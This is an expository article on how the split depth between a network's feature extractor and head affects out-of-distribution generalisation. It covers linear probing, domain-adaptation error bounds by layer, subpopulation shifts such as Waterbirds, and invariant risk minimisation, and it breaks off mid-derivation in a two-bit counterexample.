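# How the Depth of a Network's Feature Extractor Affects Out-of-Distribution Generalisation

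## What it means to split a network, and what counts as out-of-distribution

A deep neural network is a chain of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before it. Cutting the chain at any point gives two parts. The layers below the cut form the feature extractor g, which turns an input x into a representation, a list of numbers (features) that describe the input. The layers above the cut form the head f, which turns the representation into a prediction. The whole network computes f(g(x)), and the split depth is the layer at which the cut falls.

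Networks usually do well on new data that resemble their training data and worse on data that do not. The training data come from the source distribution. Accuracy on a different distribution, the target, measures out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation. When that accuracy drops, the feature extractor g may have discarded something the target requires, or the features may be adequate and the classifier f may weigh them badly. Testing a network trained end to end cannot distinguish these cases because, as *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (2022) points out, it measures how the features and classifier work together, not the quality of either. Moving the cut between g and f is one way to distinguish them. Studies that do so disagree, partly because they define "split" and "shift" differently.

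### An eight-block example

ResNet-18 is a small image classifier built from residual blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to its own input. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) lays it out as an opening convolution and pooling step, then four modules of two residual blocks each, which makes eight blocks. The number of channels (separate feature maps) rises from 64 to 512 along the way while the image grid shrinks. After the last block come only an average over the grid and one fully connected layer, as *Biologically inspired deep residual networks for computer vision applications* (2022) describes the standard design. For a 96-by-96-pixel image and ten classes, three possible cuts look like this:

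| Cut after | Output of g | What remains for the head | Weights in the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 3 | 128 channels on a 12×12 grid | Blocks 4 to 8, averaging, final linear layer | about 10.8 million |
| Block 5 | 256 channels on a 6×6 grid | Blocks 6 to 8, averaging, final linear layer | about 9.6 million |
| Block 8 | 512 channels on a 3×3 grid | Averaging, final linear layer | about 5,000 |

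The head's capacity shrinks unevenly as the cut moves deeper. The last two blocks hold about three quarters of the network's 11.2 million weights, so cuts after blocks 3 and 5 leave heads of similar size. A cut after block 8 leaves a head that can only take weighted sums of 512 averaged features. Block 8 is the penultimate layer here because its output feeds the final linear classifier.

### How studies set the split

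The table assumes that the original upper layers stay in place, but many experiments discard them. A linear probe is a linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), trained to predict the labels from the features h at layer k while the network stays frozen. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, use such probes as working classifiers, so choosing layer 5 means keeping the first five layers and discarding the rest. Last-layer retraining, which refits only the final classifier, is the same procedure at the penultimate layer. Because the probe is linear at every depth, moving it from block 8 to block 3 removes five blocks of processing without replacing them.

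A split can also mark the layer where an extra loss acts during training. Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, write an N-layer network as f_i(g_i(x)), with g_i the first i layers, and train it on labelled source data and unlabelled target data to minimise

R_S(fg) + α · d(p_S(g(x)), p_T(g(x))).

R_S is the error on the source, d is a distance between the distributions of source and target features at the cut, and α is the weight on that distance. When d is small, the representation is domain-invariant, meaning its features have nearly the same distribution in both domains. In their experiments, d comes from domain-adversarial training (DANN), which trains a second network to distinguish source features from target features and trains the extractor to make them hard to distinguish. The network has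 N layers whatever the value of i, so a deeper cut gives the extractor more layers for aligning the domains and leaves fewer for the head.

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) set a different condition for the split between feature extractor and classifier head. They look for a representation on which the same head is optimal in every training environment, where an environment is a set of data collected under particular circumstances. The distribution of the features may change between environments, as long as the best head stays the same.

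A network trained on two tasks can also be split at the point where the tasks stop sharing layers. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, trained networks to identify both an object's category and the viewpoint. In their Shared design, the two tasks share all the convolutional blocks and separate only at the fully connected layers. In the Separate design, each task has its own network. Three intermediate designs branch ResNet-18 after its first, second or third convolutional block. The split depth is then the amount of processing the two tasks share. Branching earlier also duplicates more layers, so they also tested a Shared network of double width, which performed much like the ordinary one. Their blocks are larger than the residual blocks in the table. They count four in ResNet-18, and the third ends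 where residual block 6 does.

Finally, an experimenter can choose which layers to retrain. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies surgical fine-tuning, which retrains a chosen subset of layers on a small labelled target set and keeps the source weights in every other layer. Retraining only the last layer matches the usual split into a fixed extractor and a new head. Retraining only the first block changes the extractor and keeps the old head. Retraining only a middle block leaves fixed layers on both sides, so no single cut separates the fixed layers from the retrained ones.

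In a probing study, a deeper feature extractor means more layers in the final model. In an alignment study with fixed total depth, it means a weaker head, and in a branching study, it means more shared layers. A finding that a middle depth works best in one kind of study therefore doesn't confirm the same finding in another.

### Kinds of shift

The simplest shift changes how the inputs look but not their labels. CIFAR-10-C takes the test images of CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, and adds noise, blur or altered contrast. Other test sets restyle photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, for instance as silhouettes. Changes in where the data are collected, or with what equipment, are similar. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of benchmarks, includes a tumour-detection task with training slides from some hospitals and test slides from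 another.

Koh and colleagues give this setting a formal definition that also covers the next one. They treat data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or regions, with a distribution P_d for each domain d and a weight q_d for its share:

P_train = Σ q_d^train · P_d and P_test = Σ q_d^test · P_d.

In domain generalisation, none of the test domains appear in the training data. In subpopulation shift, all of them do, but in different proportions. Average accuracy under subpopulation shift can be high even when the model fails on a rare group, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup of the test data where the model does worst.

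Waterbirds, a dataset used throughout this literature, shows how large the difference can be. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds, mostly in matching pairs. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A ResNet-50 with standard training reached 97.3% average test accuracy but 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, where the task is to tell blond from dark hair and blond men are rare, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Training methods that use group labels have since closed much of the gap. One of these is group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method, which minimises the loss of the worst-off group. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports 91.4% worst-group accuracy for it on Waterbirds.

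The definition assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same while the group's share of the data changes, but this assumption can also fail. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within the minority group of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell notably for most existing methods.

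Another kind of shift changes the link between features and labels. A spurious correlation is a link that holds in the source but fails in the target. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of cows, mostly photographed in green pastures, and camels, mostly photographed in deserts. A network can reach low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. In coloured versions of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the spurious correlation is between digit colour and label. CIFAR-Flip, one of the test cases of Lee and colleagues, is an extreme case in which the images stay the same and every label y becomes 9 − y.

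Waterbirds fits two categories of shift. The background predicts the bird in training only because the four combinations of bird and background are unequal in size, and a balanced test set removes that link. Uselis and Oh therefore list it as a subpopulation shift, while Lee and colleagues group it with CIFAR-Flip as an "output-level" shift. Readers comparing the two papers could easily mistake one dataset for two kinds of evidence.

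The largest change is to new classes or a new dataset. The old head has no outputs for the new labels, so researchers have to fit a new one. Much of the field would call this transfer learning, but work on the tunnel effect calls it "out-of-distribution" generalisation. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues proposed this effect in *The Tunnel Effect* (2023), hypothesising that late layers compress features that are already separable and so harm transfer.

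Some tests fall between these kinds. Entity-30 keeps the class "vegetables" but uses different vegetables in source and target. Madan and colleagues test new combinations of familiar categories and viewpoints. For example, training might include one car model only from the front and another only from the side, and the test then shows the first from the side.

Results for one of these shifts can't be assumed to hold for the others. Koh and colleagues cite models that withstand image corruptions but not a change of dataset, and a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently harmed it on satellite images. The best split depth on CIFAR-10-C is therefore weak evidence about the best depth on Waterbirds.

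### Source-trained and target-trained probes

Besides the layer and the shift, an experimenter must choose the data for fitting the new head. A source-trained probe is fitted only to source data and then tested on target data, which Uselis and Oh call zero-shot. A target-trained probe is fitted to labelled target data, which they call few-shot.

A probe trained on plenty of labelled target data measures whether a layer's features still contain enough information to tell the target classes apart. A source-trained probe is a harder test because the same weights have to work on both source and target data. Suppose block 8 encodes the bird in one direction of its feature space and the background in another. The background helps predict the class on source data, so a source-trained probe gives it weight and misclassifies waterbirds on land. A probe trained on balanced target data can ignore the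 background and succeed with the same features.

Uselis and Oh's Waterbirds results show how much the two measures can differ. At the penultimate layer of their ResNet, worst-group accuracy was 93.9% with a target-trained probe and 79.4% with a source-trained one. One layer earlier, the figures were 94.0% and 86.7%. The earlier layer was therefore 7.3 points better with source-trained probes, even though the two layers were nearly the same with target-trained ones.

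"Zero-shot" here means that Uselis and Oh train the probe without target labels, but they still use labelled validation data from the shifted distribution to choose the best layer.

Probing a general-purpose model involves three distributions: the pretraining data, the probe's training data and the test data. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, for example, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) fitted probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted ones, using vision models pretrained on far broader data. The probes are source-trained with respect to the corruption, but CIFAR-10 is not the data from which the models learned their features.

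### Why the penultimate layer became the default

For years, most people who needed features from a trained network took them from the penultimate layer, and early experiments supported that choice. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe and placed one after each of the sixteen residual blocks of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The probes predicted the same ImageNet classes, with no distribution shift. Validation error fell at nearly every block, from 0.94 after the first to 0.31 after the last.

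Later layers cannot contain more information about the input than earlier ones, since each layer computes its output from the one before. But linear separability, the ease with which a linear classifier can tell the classes apart, increases with depth. Alain and Bengio explained that minimising the training loss directly encourages separability in the last layer, and that separability in earlier layers arises as a by-product.

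Yosinski, Clune and colleagues had already studied transfer to new classes in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, trained an eight-layer network on one half, froze its first n layers and trained new upper layers on the other half. When n was small, their head was several layers deep, unlike a probe. Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly, layer 3 slightly less well, and layers 4 to 7 clearly worse.

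A control experiment, which copied layers back into a network for the same classes, separated two causes of the drop in accuracy. In the middle of the network, much of the drop came from cutting between layers that had adapted to each other in training, because new upper layers could not relearn that adaptation. At layers 6 and 7 the control had almost recovered, so the drop there came mainly from features specific to the old classes. By the last transferred layer, the drop was 8% when the classes were split at random and 25% when one half held man-made things and the other natural ones.

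For a task close to the original, reusing the last features and replacing only the classifier seemed to have little downside, and the probing results suggested that a linear classifier would do best on those features. They were also convenient to use. In ResNet-18, for example, the penultimate layer outputs only 512 numbers per image. *Domain-Adjusted Regression* further supported this practice in 2022 by conjecturing that ordinary training often learns features good enough for shifted data, so refitting the last linear layer on a little target data would suffice.

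But Alain and Bengio did not test their probes under distribution shift, and Yosinski and colleagues found that transferring late features hurt performance more as the tasks grew less similar. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) argued that if the tunnel effect proved universal, the use of penultimate features would need rethinking. Odonnat and colleagues add that the rise in separability was found in convolutional networks trained for a single task, and may not hold for models meant to serve many. After more than 144,000 probe evaluations on vision and language models, they describe probing the final layer as still standard practice but often suboptimal.

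## Theory: how bounds on target error change as the split moves

Learning theory gives one reason to doubt that the last layer is always the right place to cut a network into g and f. The relevant results concern unsupervised domain adaptation, where a learner has labelled source data and unlabelled target data and wants a low error rate on the target. Nobody can measure that error without target labels, so theorists bound it from above using other quantities. As the cut moves deeper, some of these quantities shrink and others grow.

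### The original bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the result from which most of this work starts. It concerns binary classification. A hypothesis h is a classifier that maps each input to 0 or 1, and the hypothesis class H is the set of classifiers available to the learner, such as all those that one network architecture can represent. The risk R_S(h) is the probability that h misclassifies a source example, and R_T(h) is the same probability on the target. R_S(h, h′) is the probability that two classifiers give different answers on a source input, which can be estimated without labels. For every h in H,

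R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + d_HΔH(S, T) + λ_H.

The second term is the divergence between the domains:

d_HΔH(S, T) = max over h, h′ in H of |R_S(h, h′) − R_T(h, h′)|.

It is large if some pair of classifiers agrees on the source but disagrees on the target, or the reverse. (The 2010 paper doubles this quantity in the definition and halves it in the bound.) The third term is the best joint risk,

λ_H = min over h′ in H of R_S(h′) + R_T(h′),

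which is large when no single classifier works well in both domains.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest joint risk. Whenever h is wrong about a target input, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*) + R_T(h, h*). By the definition of the divergence, R_T(h, h*) exceeds R_S(h, h*) by at most d_HΔH. And h and h* can disagree on a source input only if one of them is wrong, so R_S(h, h*) ≤ R_S(h) + R_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, with λ_H = R_S(h*) + R_T(h*).

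The divergence depends on both the hypothesis class and the data. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) describes the two extremes for a closely related divergence, and the same reasoning applies here. If H contains only the constant classifiers, the divergence between any two domains is zero. If H contains every possible classifier, the divergence equals the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. A richer class therefore raises the divergence, but it also lowers λ_H, because it is more likely to contain a classifier that works in both domains.

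### What happens when the extractor is fixed

To apply the theorem to a representation, treat g as fixed and let F be the set of available heads. The bound becomes

R_T(fg) ≤ R_S(fg) + D_lat(g) + λ_F(g),

where D_lat(g) is the divergence computed on the features, with pairs of heads in place of pairs of whole classifiers, and λ_F(g) is the best joint risk of any head on those features. Domain-adversarial training (DANN) tries to make the first two terms small. The third requires target labels, and it changes as g changes.

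Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, proved that for a fixed extractor the divergence is no higher, and the joint risk no lower, than for the whole class of networks. Training can therefore reduce the source error and the divergence while increasing the joint risk, which can't be measured without target labels.

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5, and target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. A classifier that answers 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is right everywhere, so the best joint risk is 0. If g adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs, both domains fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly and are perfectly aligned. But the source input −0.25, with label 1, and the target input 1.75, with label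 0, both map to 0.75. The same conflict occurs at every point of the interval, so the head's source and target errors sum to 1 whatever it predicts, and reducing its source error raises its target error by the same amount.

### Separating the extractor's share of the bound

Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2019), in *The Role of Embedding Complexity in Domain-invariant Representations*, wanted a bound that shows the effect of the choice of extractor explicitly. One option is to apply the original theorem to the whole network, with F the class of heads and G the class of extractors, but its single divergence term then mixes the two. They split it instead. For every f in F and g in G,

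R_T(fg) ≤ R_S(fg) + D_lat(g) + D_emb + λ_FG(g).

The terms after the source risk are:

- Latent divergence: D_lat(g) = max over f, f′ in F of |R_S(fg, f′g) − R_T(fg, f′g)|. The two networks share the extractor g and differ in their heads.
- Embedding complexity: D_emb = max over f in F and g, g′ in G of |R_S(fg, fg′) − R_T(fg, fg′)|. The two networks share a head and differ in their extractors.
- Joint risk: λ_FG(g) = min over f′ in F and g′ in G of 2R_S(f′g) + R_S(f′g′) + R_T(f′g′).

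The proof follows the original argument but goes through an intermediate network. Let f* and g* be the head and extractor that achieve the minimum in the joint risk. To get from the trained network fg to f*g*, first replace the head and then the extractor:

R_T(fg) ≤ R_T(fg, f*g) + R_T(f*g, f*g*) + R_T(f*g*).

The first term on the right compares two heads on the same features. Replacing the target distribution with the source adds at most the latent divergence to the bound, and the resulting source term, R_S(fg, f*g), is at most R_S(fg) + R_S(f*g). The next term compares two extractors under the same head. Here the same replacement adds at most the embedding complexity, and the resulting source term is at most R_S(f*g) + R_S(f*g*). The sum contains R_S(f*g) twice, which gives the factor of 2 in the joint risk.

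In the fixed-extractor bound, the hidden term includes the target risk of the g that training produced. In the embedding complexity bound, g affects the joint risk only through its source error, which can be estimated from labelled data, and the target risk is that of whichever extractor in G does best. The trade-off is an added term, embedding complexity, which measures how differently two extractors can behave on the target while behaving alike on the source, or the reverse.

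### The bound at each layer

A network with N layers can be cut after any layer i from 1 to N − 1, giving h = f_i g_i. The theorem applies to each cut:

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + D_lat(i) + D_emb(i) + λ(i).

The left side and the source risk are the same in every case, since the network is the same. Chuang and colleagues proved that two of the other terms move in opposite directions. For any i ≤ j,

D_emb(i) ≤ D_emb(j) and D_lat(i) ≥ D_lat(j).

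Both inequalities follow from comparing which pairs of networks each cut allows. With a cut after layer 3, for example, embedding complexity compares networks that may differ in layers 1 to 3 but must share all later layers. With a cut after layer 5, they may differ in layers 1 to 5. Every pair allowed at the shallower cut is also allowed at the deeper one, because networks that may differ in layers 4 and 5 don't have to. Embedding complexity is a maximum over the allowed pairs, and adding pairs can't lower a maximum, so it rises or stays the same as the cut moves deeper.

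For latent divergence, the containment is reversed. The shallower cut allows every pair of networks that the deeper cut allows, and more, so it has the larger maximum. With the cut after layer 5, the two networks share the trained layers 1 to 5 and can differ only above them. With the cut after layer 3, they share only the trained layers 1 to 3, so layers 4 and 5 can take any weights, including the trained ones.

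A deeper cut weakens the head, giving it fewer ways to tell the domains apart, but makes the extractor more flexible, giving it more ways to align them wrongly. With no layers in the extractor, embedding complexity is zero and latent divergence equals the original d_HΔH. With no layers in the head, these two values are swapped.

All N − 1 bounds hold at once, so the smallest one applies to the network no matter which layer the alignment loss acted on. Chuang and colleagues used this to motivate a training method that aligns the domains at many layers together, to avoid choosing a single layer.

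### A two-dimensional example

To show how a flexible extractor can go wrong, Chuang and colleagues describe a problem with two-dimensional inputs and a one-dimensional representation. Source and target inputs do not overlap, and positives are slightly more common in the source, with P_S(y = 1) = P_T(y = 1) + 2ε. In a simplified four-point version with ε = 0.05, the first coordinate, x₁, gives the class and the second, x₂, gives the domain.

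| Group | Input (x₁, x₂) | Label | Share of its domain | Linear extractor: x₁ | Nonlinear extractor: x₁ · x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source positives | (1, 1) | 1 | 55% | 1 | 1 |
| Source negatives | (−1, 1) | 0 | 45% | −1 | −1 |
| Target positives | (1, −1) | 1 | 45% | 1 | −1 |
| Target negatives | (−1, −1) | 0 | 55% | −1 | 1 |

The head predicts class 1 when the feature is positive. Training here minimises the source error plus the total variation distance between the two feature distributions, with a weight of 1 on the distance.

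The linear extractor keeps x₁ and discards x₂, and its error is 0 on both the source and the target. The feature equals 1 for 55% of the source and 45% of the target, so the distance and the objective are both 0.10, or 2ε. No linear extractor achieves a lower objective.

The nonlinear extractor multiplies the coordinates. The source error is again 0, and the feature now equals 1 for 55% of each domain, so the distance is 0 and the objective reaches its lowest possible value. However, the extractor gives target negatives the same feature value as source positives, which are equally common, so every target prediction is wrong. Minimising the objective over both extractors therefore selects this one.

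Restricting G to linear maps solves the problem here, but not always. In an example from Johansson and colleagues, the label depends on whether x₂ is positive. Source inputs fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters of a square, and target inputs fill the other two. The extractor must keep exactly one of the two coordinates. Each coordinate on its own has the same distribution in both domains, so either choice gives perfect alignment, and either allows zero source error. Keeping x₂ gives a target error of 0, but keeping x₁ gives a target error of 1, because x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs throughout the source and the same sign throughout the target. The class contains only these two linear extractors, yet we cannot tell which one is good from the source labels and unlabelled target data.

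Embedding complexity does capture this danger. Suppose two networks share a head with its threshold at zero, and the head receives x₁ in one network and x₂ in the other. The networks then disagree on every source input and on no target input, so the term takes its maximum value of 1, even though the class is tiny. The term measures how differently the available extractors can act in the two domains, and the number of layers is only a rough guide to that.

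### Limits of the layer-by-layer bound

The two inequalities allow a best cut in the middle of the network, but they do not guarantee one. Both cases below satisfy them, with numbers invented for illustration:

| | Cut after layer 2 | Cut after layer 4 | Cut after layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: latent + embedding | 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45 | 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 | 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50 |
| Case B: latent + embedding | 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45 | 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65 | 0.10 + 0.35 = 0.45 |

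The middle cut has the lowest sum in case A and the highest in case B. Chuang and colleagues therefore say only that there "might be" an optimal cut, but they found one in experiments with DANN.

The sum also leaves out the joint risk λ(i). They state no inequality for it, and the containment argument fails. At the shallower cut, the layers between the two cuts can take any weights, but the weights must be the same in all three parts of the term. At the deeper cut, the part that uses the trained extractor must keep the trained weights in those layers, while the other two parts may use different ones, so neither set of options contains the other. The simpler joint risk of the fixed-extractor bound, λ_F(g), however, can only rise with depth, because a shorter head has fewer ways to use the same trained layers.

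The latent-divergence inequality compares different cuts of one network with fixed weights. Experimenters who move the alignment loss train a new network for each position, so the inequality does not rank those networks. The theorem also gives only upper bounds, so a network with a smaller upper bound may still have a higher target error.

Calculating the bounds would help, but it is hard because the divergences are maxima over all pairs of networks in a class. Training can find a pair with a large difference, but perhaps not the largest, so the resulting estimate may be too low to serve as an upper bound. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) point this out in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, a review of 25 published adaptation bounds. They found that 22 of the bounds contained a term that cannot be estimated without target labels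 or further assumptions, and that none of the original papers had computed its whole bound.

Even when someone can compute a bound, it may be vacuous, meaning that it is 1 or more and so says nothing about an error rate. The 2010 theorem includes a correction for estimating the divergence from m′ unlabelled samples per domain,

4 √((2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′),

where δ is the allowed probability of failure and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on the 512 features at ResNet-18's penultimate layer, d is 513. With 10,000 images per domain and δ = 0.05, the correction alone is about 4.0. Breitholtz and Johansson tested four more modern bounds on digit images and X-rays, in conditions chosen to favour them. All four were vacuous until they used part of the training data to set a better starting point for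 the analysis, which made some of them informative.

The embedding complexity term has this problem even in the four-point example. Suppose G contains all linear maps and the head may put its threshold anywhere. With the threshold at −2, the extractors x₂ and 3x₂ give source features of 1 and 3, both above the threshold, so the two networks agree. On the target the features are −1 and −3, on opposite sides of the threshold, so the networks always disagree and the term equals 1. The theorem identifies a real source of error, but its bound is vacuous here for both the linear class that solves the problem and the nonlinear class that fails.

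Estimates on real networks also tended to be too high. Chuang and colleagues approximated the first two terms of the original bound for classifiers trained only on source data. Their estimates differed from the true target error by 0.45 on average for digits and 0.28 for objects. Including λ_H, which they left out, could only have raised the estimates further.

Finally, estimating or reducing the divergence requires unlabelled target data. Many probing studies have none during training and fit their probes only on source data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, includes an impossibility result for this setting: when two different target problems are compatible with the same source data, no learner that sees only the source can guarantee a low error on both. The theorem also does not cover transfer to new classes, because it assumes that source and target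 have the same labels.

### Later bounds

Some later work disputes the aim of making features invariant. Zhao and colleagues proved that invariance itself causes errors when the classes have different frequencies in the two domains. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both, the head must predict positives equally often in both. With 80% positives in the source and 20% in the target, it can't be right about both. In general,

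R_S(fg) + R_T(fg) ≥ ½ (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features))²,

provided the labels differ between domains at least as much as the features do. Here d_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between source and target, which ranges from 0 to 1. In the 80/20 case with perfectly aligned features, the formula gives a combined error of at least 0.14. Simple counting gives 0.6, so the formula is far from tight, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge for their own example. They also trained DANN on pairs of digit datasets with different class frequencies. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept improving. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) draws the same conclusion from a similar bound, calling such methods "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ.

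This matters for the choice of layer. If source and target features have the same distribution at layer 3, they have the same distribution at every later layer, since the same function acts on both, but they may still differ at earlier layers. Exact alignment at an early layer is therefore a stricter requirement than at a late one, though either is enough to force these errors.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the best joint risk with the difference between the two domains' true labelling rules. That difference is zero under covariate shift, where each input has the same label probabilities in both domains. But as Johansson and colleagues point out, domains that share a labelling rule for raw inputs may not share one for features, because an extractor can merge inputs that have different labels. They proposed instead measuring how far the source data cover the regions where target data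 fall. This avoids penalising harmless differences in how often features occur in each domain, but Chuang and colleagues object that in most standard adaptation benchmarks the two domains have no common support.

The largest practical improvement came from giving up the worst case. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, bound the error of one trained classifier h, so they don't need a maximum over all pairs. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with h on the source and disagree with it on the target. If the critic's disagreement grows from source to target by at least as much as the true error does, then

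R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + R_T(h, critic) − R_S(h, critic),

plus a small correction for sample size. The condition is an assumption, and it can fail, but it is plausible because nobody chose the true labels to make h look bad.

The critics are linear, and the layer they read from affects the result. Across 11 vision datasets, excluding networks trained with domain-adversarial methods, critics on the penultimate features gave bounds that held in every case but exceeded the true error by 0.28 on average. Critics on the logits, the network's final class scores, gave bounds that held in 98.9% of cases, with an average gap of 0.15. Four earlier methods, designed to predict target error accurately rather than bound it, gave estimates at or above the true error in only 12% to 30% of cases. Reading from a later layer restricts the critic, which tightens the bound but makes it fail slightly more often, much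 as a weaker head lowers the latent divergence.

For domain-adversarial networks, the bounds computed from logits held in only 75% of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected this. A critic that disagrees with h mostly on the target can also tell the domains apart, and domain-adversarial training removes the features it would need to do so. The critic then finds little disagreement even if the true error is high. This method is therefore most likely to underestimate error for the networks that the layer-by-layer theory was written to describe.

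The critic is also hard to train, because gradient methods cannot maximise disagreement directly and need a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that the earlier substitutes, including Rosenfeld and Garg's, can be optimised perfectly and still miss the critic with the most disagreement, which would make the bound too low. Their replacement does not have this flaw when data is unlimited and critics are unrestricted, and it found larger disagreement in almost 80% of the cases they tested.

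Others have kept the original structure and refined its terms. Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, derived new bounds from a different family of divergences, including one that tightens faster as the sample grows. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) gives a bound whose domain term depends on the complexity of both the feature extractor and the discriminator, the network trained to tell the domains apart. The discriminator's capacity therefore matters too, although the layer-by-layer bound has no separate term for it.

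None of these results covers the now common practice of starting from a large pretrained model whose original training data are neither the source nor the target. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) describes existing adaptation theory as insufficient for analysing the error of such models and calls for new tools.

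## Theory: how the head's capacity changes what counts as invariant

The adaptation bounds compare the distributions of source and target features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the 2019 proposal of Arjovsky and colleagues, compares the best heads instead. It uses labelled data from several training environments and no data from the target. Training looks for an extractor g and a head f that

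minimise Σ_e R_e(fg), subject to R_e(fg) ≤ R_e(f′g) for every head f′ in F and every training environment e.

Here R_e is the risk in environment e, and F is the set of allowed heads. Being the best head on the pooled data isn't enough.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a small regression problem. An input X₁ has variance σ², the label Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and a second input X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. The two environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. If g keeps both inputs, the best linear head gives X₁ and X₂ weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second, so no single head is best in both. If g keeps only X₁, the best weight is 1 in both. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training on the pooled data, relies mostly on X₂ and fails when the link between X₂ and Y changes. Matching the feature distributions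 across environments would not select X₁ either, because its variance differs between them.

### From unrestricted heads to a single number

Suppose F contains every function of the features. For squared error and for cross-entropy with two classes, the best head then depends only on the expected label given the features, and IRM's condition becomes

E_e[Y | g(X) = z] = E_e′[Y | g(X) = z]

for every pair of environments e and e′ and every feature value z that occurs in both. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, restates this for cross-entropy: once the features are known, the environment carries no further information about the label. Constant features satisfy the condition too, which is why the objective also minimises the risk. And because it covers only shared values of z, an extractor that gives each environment its own feature values passes automatically.

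A smaller F contains fewer heads that f must match, so the condition depends on where the network is split. If the cut comes after layer 3, the trained network must do at least as well in each environment as every network with the same layers 1 to 3. If it comes after layer 5, the comparison covers only networks with the same layers 1 to 5, all of which the layer 3 comparison already includes. A trained network that meets the condition at layer 3 therefore also meets it at layer 5, but the reverse need not hold.

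The practical version, IRMv1, puts the cut at the very end. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted to avoid solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment at every training step. They first considered penalising the distance between f and the best head in each environment, but that penalty behaves badly. As g shrinks X₂ towards zero, the best head multiplies it back up by an ever larger factor, and the penalty jumps when X₂ finally disappears. They then noted that an extractor can compensate for any invertible change to the head, for example by doubling the features when the head's weights halve. The head can therefore stay fixed while only the extractor learns. IRMv1 treats the whole network as the extractor, with multiplication by w = 1 as the head:

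minimise Σ_e [ R_e(g) + λ · (dR_e(w·g)/dw at w = 1)² ].

The penalty is zero when no common rescaling of the predictions would lower the risk in any environment. The weight λ sets its strength.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) proved in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that when the extractor can be any function, linear heads on any number of features allow exactly the same predictors as a head that is a single number. This is because the extractor can compute the final score itself and output it as one feature. They also proved that unrestricted heads allow only some of these predictors. Making a linear head wider therefore doesn't make the invariance test stricter, but making it nonlinear can.

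### A counterexample with two bits

To show how much the single number misses, Kamath and colleagues reduced coloured MNIST to two bits. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ is the digit's shape and differs from Y 10% of the time in every environment. X₂ is its colour and differs from Y with probability β, which is 0.2 and 0.25 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment. The loss is half the squared error. Only shape has a stable link to the label, and the best predictor from shape alone is 0.8·X₁.

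Take a predictor g = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂. The IRMv1 penalty is zero when E[g²] = E[gY] in each environment. With b = 1 − 2β, this means

w₁² + w₂² + 1.6·b·w₁w₂ = 0.8·w₁ + b·w₂.

Only b changes between environments, so the terms with b and those without it must balance separately:

1.6·w₁w₂ = w₂ and w₁² + w₂² = 0.8·w₁.

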